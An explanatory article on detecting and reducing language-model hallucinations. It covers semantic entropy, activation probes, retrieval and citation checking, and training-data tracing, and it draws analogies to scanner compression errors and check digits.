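Farquhar and colleagues scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1, and chance is 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. The main drawback is the need to generate and compare ten answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy that achieves the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average.

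### Errors that recur in every answer

Whether repetition exposes an error depends on how the model spreads its probability across possible answers. If a wrong year has a probability of 50%, ten samples will all agree on it about once in a thousand tries. At 95%, they will all agree on it about 60% of the time. When limited memory makes dozens of false birthdays each as probable as the true one, as in the example based on Guo and Li's theorem, the answers should vary a lot and repetition should expose the error.

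Farquhar acknowledged this gap when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put trivia and science questions to four models and took each model's most likely answer and 15 random samples. They then separated the errors that recurred in every answer from those that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on those that recurred. It can do worse than chance because a recurring error has almost no entropy, while correct answers sometimes vary a little and are therefore rated more likely to be wrong.

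Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary, but about as many recurring errors, or slightly more. This check may therefore miss a larger share of errors as models grow.

The sampling settings probably made some errors look more stable than they were. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a wrong year has a probability of 80% and the only alternative has 20%, this raises the wrong year's probability to 94%. All 15 samples would then agree about 40% of the time, compared with 4% at the settings Farquhar and colleagues used.

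Long answers are also difficult to check. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. In four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on average. This is probably because one false detail makes the next easier to predict. A biography that has already named the wrong university, for instance, is very likely to name the wrong city too. The lower average doesn't show how many false claims the check would miss, because that also depends on how true claims score.

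On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.60, and other comparisons of repeated answers scored 0.58. A detector that combined 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.82 in its best run.

Asking a language model the same question again only loosely resembles rescanning a page. Rescanning compresses the page again, while asking again repeats only the decoding, from the same parameters. Decoding a faulty JBIG2 file twice would give the same wrong digit both times. The equivalent of scanning the page on a different machine is asking a separately trained model.

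There is some evidence that this helps. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made recurring errors. Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the writing model and compared their probabilities for each token. After a false claim began, the writing model's uncertainty halved within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Adjusting the probabilities to reduce the spread of that disagreement cut false claims in the rest of the text by 35–74% in six models. But anyone who can run the stronger model could also have it write the answer.

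### Checking facts against each other

The first errors in Kriesel's scans came to light because a wrong room size or cost contradicted something else on the page.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a way to find similar contradictions in a language model's writing by cross-questioning it. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They then split the biographies into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and they calculated the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. Regenerating each sentence would have been an unfair test, because a model may write about someone's family the first time and their profession the second.

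This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. But with two questions per claim, checking a biography with seven claims would take 42 extra answers. The method also misses any false claim that the model repeats in answer to every question, and it was tested on only 150 claims.

Rules about dates and sums could expose other errors, though this is an analogy with the scans, not an experimental result. An engineer born in 1926 who died in 1991 can't have died aged 72, so a biography with all three numbers must contain an error. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't show which number is wrong. It also misses the error if the model first replaced 1926 with 1928 and then worked out the age from the wrong year. The runs of false claims that Chakrabarti found suggest that this could happen often, so it would be safer to ask for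 each fact in a separate conversation.

These rules would probably catch fewer errors in a model's answers than in a scan. A scanner substitutes characters by shape, so a 65 can become an 85 even where 85 makes no sense, whereas a language model supplies details that fit the context. If it has lost the birth year of an engineer who graduated in 1948, it will probably give a year in the 1920s, which passes any rule about the usual age of graduates.

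### Check digits

Some numbers include a digit whose only purpose is to reveal errors. The last digit of an ISBN depends on the twelve before it. Multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results has to give a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7, the sum is

9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 + 7 = 100

Changing one digit changes the sum by 1 to 9, or by three times that amount, and neither can be a multiple of 10. The check therefore catches every single-digit substitution, but it misses some other errors.

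| Change | Resulting number | Sum | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 6 becomes an 8 | 978-0-308-40615-7 | 102 | No |
| Both 6s become 8s | 978-0-308-40815-7 | 108 | No |
| A 6 and a 0 become 8s | 978-0-308-48615-7 | 110 | Yes |
| The neighbouring 6 and 1 change places | 978-0-306-40165-7 | 90 | Yes |

The check never catches a swap of neighbouring digits that differ by 5. The ISSN, a similar number for journals, multiplies each digit by a different number and requires the total to be a multiple of 11, so it catches every swap of neighbouring digits. The Library of Congress' *Calculating the check digit* explains that the check digit guards against transcription errors.

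Someone who copies a number usually gets most of it right, but a language model that has lost an ISBN may get most of the digits wrong, and about one random ISBN in ten passes the check. Another book's real ISBN always passes, as does an invented one if the model calculated the check digit correctly. These limits follow from the arithmetic and don't show how often models' false ISBNs pass in practice. Most facts, including birthdays and names, have no check digit.

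### Decoders that can declare failure

A decoder that can't tell a 6 from an 8 could report the digit as unreadable. Communications engineers call this an erasure, and a wrong message that the decoder accepts an undetected error. Forney (1968) worked out the best trade-off between the two in *Exponential error bounds for erasure, list, and decision feedback schemes*, and Merhav (2007) restates the result in *Error Exponents of Erasure/List Decoding Revisited via Moments of Distance Enumerators*.

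A sender transmits one of many possible messages over a noisy line. The decoder receives a signal y and calculates how likely each possible message would have been to produce it. It accepts message m only if

P(y | xₘ) / Σ P(y | xₘ′) ≥ e^(nT)

The sum covers all the other messages, n is the length of the transmission, and T is a threshold of zero or more. If no message passes, the decoder declares an erasure. Forney proved that no other rule gives fewer undetected errors for the same number of erasures.

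Forney also derived upper limits on how often the decoder fails. If the limit on all failures, including erasures, is e^(−n·E), the limit on undetected errors is e^(−n·(E + T)), which is smaller by a factor of e^(nT). With a length n of 100 and a threshold T of 0.05, that factor is about 148. But a higher threshold also makes E smaller, so the decoder rejects more messages it would have decoded correctly.

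If all messages are equally likely at the start, the ratio in Forney's rule equals the odds that m is correct, p/(1 − p). The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models has the same form, with the penalty for a wrong answer as the threshold. With a penalty of 9 points, an answer with a 95% chance of being right passes because its odds are 19, but one with an 85% chance fails because its odds are about 5.7.

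The two rules match exactly, but applying Forney's result to language models is still an analogy. Forney's result assumes an accurate model of the noise, so the decoder's probabilities are correct, but a language model's may not be. Engineers also choose messages that are hard to confuse, whereas an error in ordinary text can change 1926 to 1928, which is an equally valid year. If some false claims have exactly the same score as facts, as in Guo and Li's theorem, no threshold on that score can separate them.

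### Token probabilities and self-assessment

The measure of confidence that needs the least extra computation is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, because the model has already calculated the log-probabilities. However, this average mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. Another option is to show the model its own answer, ask one more question about whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the score. Users who can't see the probabilities can ask for a confidence level in words.

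Researchers with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it calculates as it processes text) can use examples to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is correct. Tan and colleagues compared these methods on the same four models. The scores are AUROCs, and each range covers all the models and both question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that recur in every sample |
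|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Every method did worse on recurring errors, but the probes still caught many of them. This suggests that a model's activations can contain signs of an error even when its answers never vary. The probes lost some accuracy when moved between trivia and science.

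For the last row, a second model read the first one's answer, and a probe on the second model's activations contributed to the score. This takes much less compute than generating ten answers because the second model processes the text only once. In a separate comparison, even verifiers with 3 billion parameters helped a little, but those with about 70 billion helped more.

### Features for familiar names

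A probe may partly detect familiarity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on features (patterns of activation that correspond to particular concepts) in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, one group of features makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress that reply, and the model answers. For the unknown name Michael Batkin, the default remained active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

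The same thing can happen without any intervention if the model recognizes a name but lacks the relevant fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the right field that Karpathy did not write. Features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

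So recognizing a name can stop a model from refusing even when it doesn't know the fact. This could help explain why models in *HalluHard* sometimes abstained more often on invented subjects than on obscure real ones. But the evidence comes from a few prompts, and some of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Tracing even a short prompt took researchers several hours, so this method can be used to explain errors but isn't practical for catching them.

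### Detectors of invented entities

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector that runs while a model writes. It looks for invented entities such as names, dates and citations. To get training examples, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for every entity in thousands of model-written texts and label those it could not confirm. The simplest probe then takes the activations h for each token and calculates

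p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The highest score of any token in an entity becomes the entity's score, because the error may be confined to one token. In "born in 2002", for instance, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. A second version also trains an adapter.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes had training examples from only the first two kinds of text.

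| Method | Long factual texts | Trivia | Medical texts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapter | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The probes transferred well to medical texts and fairly well to mathematics, although the errors in mathematics don't involve entities. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts. Probes could also check text from other models, scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower in most cases, which suggests that they detect more than a single model's uncertainty. Text from larger models was harder to check, perhaps because the smaller models did not encode the facts needed to identify true statements in it.

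A simple probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the activations, and the web searches for training examples are expensive. The labels are also imperfect. In a test with 904 errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

When set to flag 10% of genuine entities, the best probes found about 70% of the invented ones in long texts. In a text with 80 genuine entities and 20 invented ones, a reader would get about 22 warnings, 8 of them false, and 6 invented entities would go unflagged. Obeso and colleagues also warn that many errors connect real things wrongly, so there is no invented entity to find. Many plausible substitutions are errors of this kind, such as crediting a real researcher with someone else's paper. The labels sometimes covered whole phrases, which may have helped the probes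 catch some of these errors.

A final experiment used the probe as an erasure rule. If any token's score crossed a threshold, the program stopped the answer and replied that it didn't know. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and fewer than 30% of its attempts were correct. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but thresholds strict enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

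## Checks that go back to the original

Asking a model again or measuring its confidence can only reveal what the model has stored. If its parameters no longer distinguish 1926 from 1928, neither check can recover the right year, but an outside source can, because it adds information. In the example of the engineer whose true birth year had a probability of 1/8, any accurate biography supplies the missing 3 bits.

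### From residuals to retrieval

Retrieval is the nearest counterpart in language models to the difference images that correct a scanner's bad matches. A program searches the Web or a document collection and adds the results to the prompt, so the model can read the engineer's birth year instead of recalling it.

Retrieval differs from a difference image in that it supplies a document rather than a correction. An encoder computes each difference image from the original page and ties it to one spot, and the decoder applies it every time. With retrieval, the model usually has to decide to search, write a query, choose the right document and copy the right detail from it. The document may be wrong, or it may describe another engineer with the same name.

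A faulty memory can also affect the search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) distinguishes between finding an answer by following evidence and guessing it from memory, then searching for confirmation. If a model has the wrong birth year for someone, such as 1928, and includes it in the query, the search may return a different person born that year.

### How much search reduces errors

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models the same 783 questions with and without web search. The facts all predated the models' training cutoffs, so they could in principle have been in the training data. In the paper's current version, which reports tests from August 2026, the models could search up to twice per question but were not required to.

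| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% |

Search eliminated between 51% and 68% of the failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 used search on 681 of the questions. Compared with its answers without search, 295 wrong answers became right, 33 right answers became wrong, and 143 stayed wrong. In a sample of its remaining errors, 58% came from a badly written query, 27% from poor sources, and 15% from misusing a good source, so finding the right document was a bigger problem than reading it.

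Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. The models answered 61–71% of them correctly. They didn't run a search on 6–12% of the questions, and they got all of those wrong. When a separate program ran a Google search and put a summary of the top two results in the prompt, the same models scored 85–91%. Skipping a search saves only about one cent.

Kale reports that access to search made the models overconfident, but the published figures don't fit this explanation. The reported gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy is 27 points. Because the model was right 84.6% of the time, its confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 15.4 points on average.

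Long answers show a similar improvement. On FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, GPT-5's reasoning version had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without browsing (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0% with it (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). On prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use, 4.5% of the same model's claims were incorrect even with browsing (OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*).

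Far more errors remain on harder questions. On *HalluHard*, which asks about specialized subjects such as court cases and medical guidelines, search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30%. This test is also stricter, because a claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. All these models are now several generations old, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the error rates.

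### Errors with the source in view

A model can still make mistakes when it has the right document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them documents of up to 32,000 tokens and telling them to answer from those documents alone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave acceptable answers 74.2% of the time. The score applies to whole answers, which are often long, so it doesn't mean a quarter of all statements were wrong.

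Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 98,020 claims from the summaries above Google's search results in March and April 2026 and compared them with the pages the summaries cited. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. The 4.1% comes closest to plausible substitution, because those claims differed from what was in the source. The quality of a source had little to do with whether the summary represented it accurately, so a citation to a respected website is weak evidence that a claim is right.

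*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports much worse results for Google's summaries on medical questions. An automatic checker found support for only 47.1% of the statements it could compare with a cited page. Correcting for the checker being stricter than human readers raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error of more than ten points either way. The subject and the method of checking may each explain part of the difference from Xu and colleagues' results.

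### Checking a citation

There are three things to check in a citation:

1. Does the source exist? A dead link doesn't settle this. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) looks for dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed. If not, the model probably invented the address, though no archive covers the whole Web.
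2. Do the author, title, year and identifier belong to that source? This catches references that combine real and invented details.
3. Does the source support the claim?

The last check takes the most work. In one example from *HalluHard*, a model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA test and described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time. Only someone who opened the paper would notice the error.

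When a model is asked for an exact quotation, a program can do part of the checking by searching the source for those words. This exposes invented quotations, but a real quotation may still not support the claim next to it.

Two graduate students needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims for *HalluHard*, roughly five minutes per claim. An automatic judge that read the full sources agreed with them 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. So automatic checking is useful for finding suspicious claims, but it makes too many mistakes to be the final check on a drug dose. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that search helped models detect and correct wrong details, such as one university substituted for another, but helped stronger models only a little.

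### Tracing an answer to its training text

The original for a language model is its training data, and for a few models anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares answers from the OLMo models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training text.

The tool relies on an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it. All copies of a phrase then sit next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, about 42 times for a list of this length. For each answer, OLMoTrace:

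1. finds the longest word sequences that also appear in the training text;
2. keeps the ones that are long or contain rare words, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer;
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each sequence and ranks them by relevance.

This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. In one example, OLMo writes that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool shows web pages with the same words. A user can then open the original page and judge whether to trust it.

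A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they are true or that the model learned them from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. If a model gives the engineer's birth year as 1928, the words "was born in 1928" will match many biographies of other people. Similarly, a false 8 in a scan exactly matches an 8 elsewhere on the page.

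The absence of a match proves even less, because the training text may express the same fact in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that just renaming the variables in code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, except for very short passages.

Searching the training data could still help explain an error. If a model gives the engineer's birth year as 1928 but its training text has 1926, missing coverage can't be the cause. The model must have stored the fact badly, failed to recall it or relied on a conflicting source. Nobody outside DeepSeek can run this check on DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays, because the training data are not public.

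### Tests with known answers

Kriesel's most systematic test used a page of numbers chosen in advance, so every difference between the page and the scan was an error. Kriesel also published an error-free image of the page so that other owners could print and scan it on their own machines. *HalluWorld* (2026) similarly tests language models on artificial worlds in which every fact is known, so a program can mark the answers.

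A test of memory needs facts that the model can learn only from its training data. A developer could build one as follows:

1. Invent 3,000 names and give each a random four-digit code. A model that has lost a code can guess it only once in 10,000 tries.
2. Ask the model for the codes before training, to make sure that it can't already produce them.
3. Add the facts to the training data in varied wording, some of them once and others 10 or 100 times.
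4. After training, ask for each code in a separate conversation, with wording that did not appear in the training data. Allow the model to say that it doesn't know.
5. Include other invented names that never appeared in the training data. Wrong codes for these names show how often the model guesses when coverage is missing.
6. Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

*TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark that also adds facts through training, but keeps only those that the model answers correctly afterwards. This selection makes sense for tracing where a correct answer came from, but in a test for lost facts it would remove the errors the test is meant to find.

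The number of facts determines how low an error rate the test can establish. If each answer has an independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of seeing no wrong answers in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Facts tested | Wrong answers | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
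|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to facts like those in the test. A perfect result for codes that appeared 100 times doesn't show how accurate the model is on codes that appeared once, just as a clean scan of large print doesn't show how accurately 7-point digits will scan. To establish the 1% limit separately for facts seen once, 10 times and 100 times, the developer needs about 300 facts in each group. The number of right answers also matters, because a model that abstained on every question would have no wrong answers.

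The formula also requires independent errors. Scanning one page ten times on Kriesel's WorkCentre 7535 would have repeated the same errors, so the scans would not have been ten separate tests. Asking a model for the same code repeatedly has the same problem.

Users can test how accurately a model copies from a document by putting random codes in a long one and asking the model to copy some of them, much as Liang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-OCR with random letters. This doesn't measure recall, which most users can't test the same way because they can't add facts to the model's training data. To measure errors in real answers, users have to compare a random sample of claims with reliable sources. At five minutes per claim, checking 300 claims would take 25 hours.

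### The German rule for scanned records

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a guideline on "replacement scanning", in which an organization scans its paper records and then destroys them. The PDF Association reported that from 16 March 2015 the BSI prohibited pattern matching and substitution, the compression method that had caused the Xerox errors, for such scans, along with soft pattern matching.

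The guideline's 2017 version, BSI's *TR RESISCAN* (2017), says that both lossless and lossy compression are suitable in principle, but that methods using "symbol coding" must not be used. The rule therefore depends on how a method can fail rather than on whether it loses information, so an ordinary JPEG can comply if it is readable enough. Kriesel's timeline calls this a ban on JBIG2 for archiving, but the rule doesn't mention the format, and JBIG2 files that don't reuse symbols appear to remain acceptable.

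The BSI gives two reasons. A faulty or imprecise encoder may swap characters and change the meaning of a document. Even with a correct encoder, nobody can reliably verify that the scan matches the paper, so the scan lacks the necessary legal certainty. Kriesel had made a similar argument about all Xerox scans that reused shapes, even those without errors.

The BSI guideline is only a recommendation unless a law makes it binding. German federal authorities may destroy scanned paper only if the scanning process is state of the art and the scan matches the paper in image and content. According to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, the guideline can serve as the standard for "state of the art". If an office scans paper only for working purposes, it has to keep the paper for as long as it keeps the file.

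The guideline also forbids destroying the originals before a quality check. For large volumes of ordinary documents, staff may inspect regular samples instead of every page. Sampling works well for finding missing or unreadable pages, but poorly for finding swapped digits. If 1% of documents contain a swapped digit, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Even when the sample includes one, staff will probably miss the error unless they compare the scan with the paper. Because the guideline prohibits the method, staff don't have to rely on an inspection that would probably miss these errors.

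### Requiring models to look up exact details

A comparable rule for language models would let them explain a subject from memory but require them to look up exact names, numbers, dates and references, which are often random facts. Kale recommends separate retrieval systems rather than a model's built-in search for legal, medical and scientific work, where users need to control the sources and check them later.

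Such a rule is harder to enforce than the German one. Disabling symbol coding in a scanner prevents it from reusing shapes, but a language model told to use a source can cite the right page and still write a number from memory. The models in *HalluHard* had instructions to cite a source for every factual claim, but many of their claims were still unsupported.

Software can enforce part of the rule. It can reject factual statements without a citation, which made up about a fifth of all statements in the medical summaries. It can also check whether each number in an answer appears in the cited source, but it may miss a wrong number that appears there for another reason, such as a year of death given as a year of birth. For details stored in a database, such as ISBNs or drug doses, the safest design has ordinary software copy the value into the answer. The model then can't change the value,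 but the software still has to select the right record.
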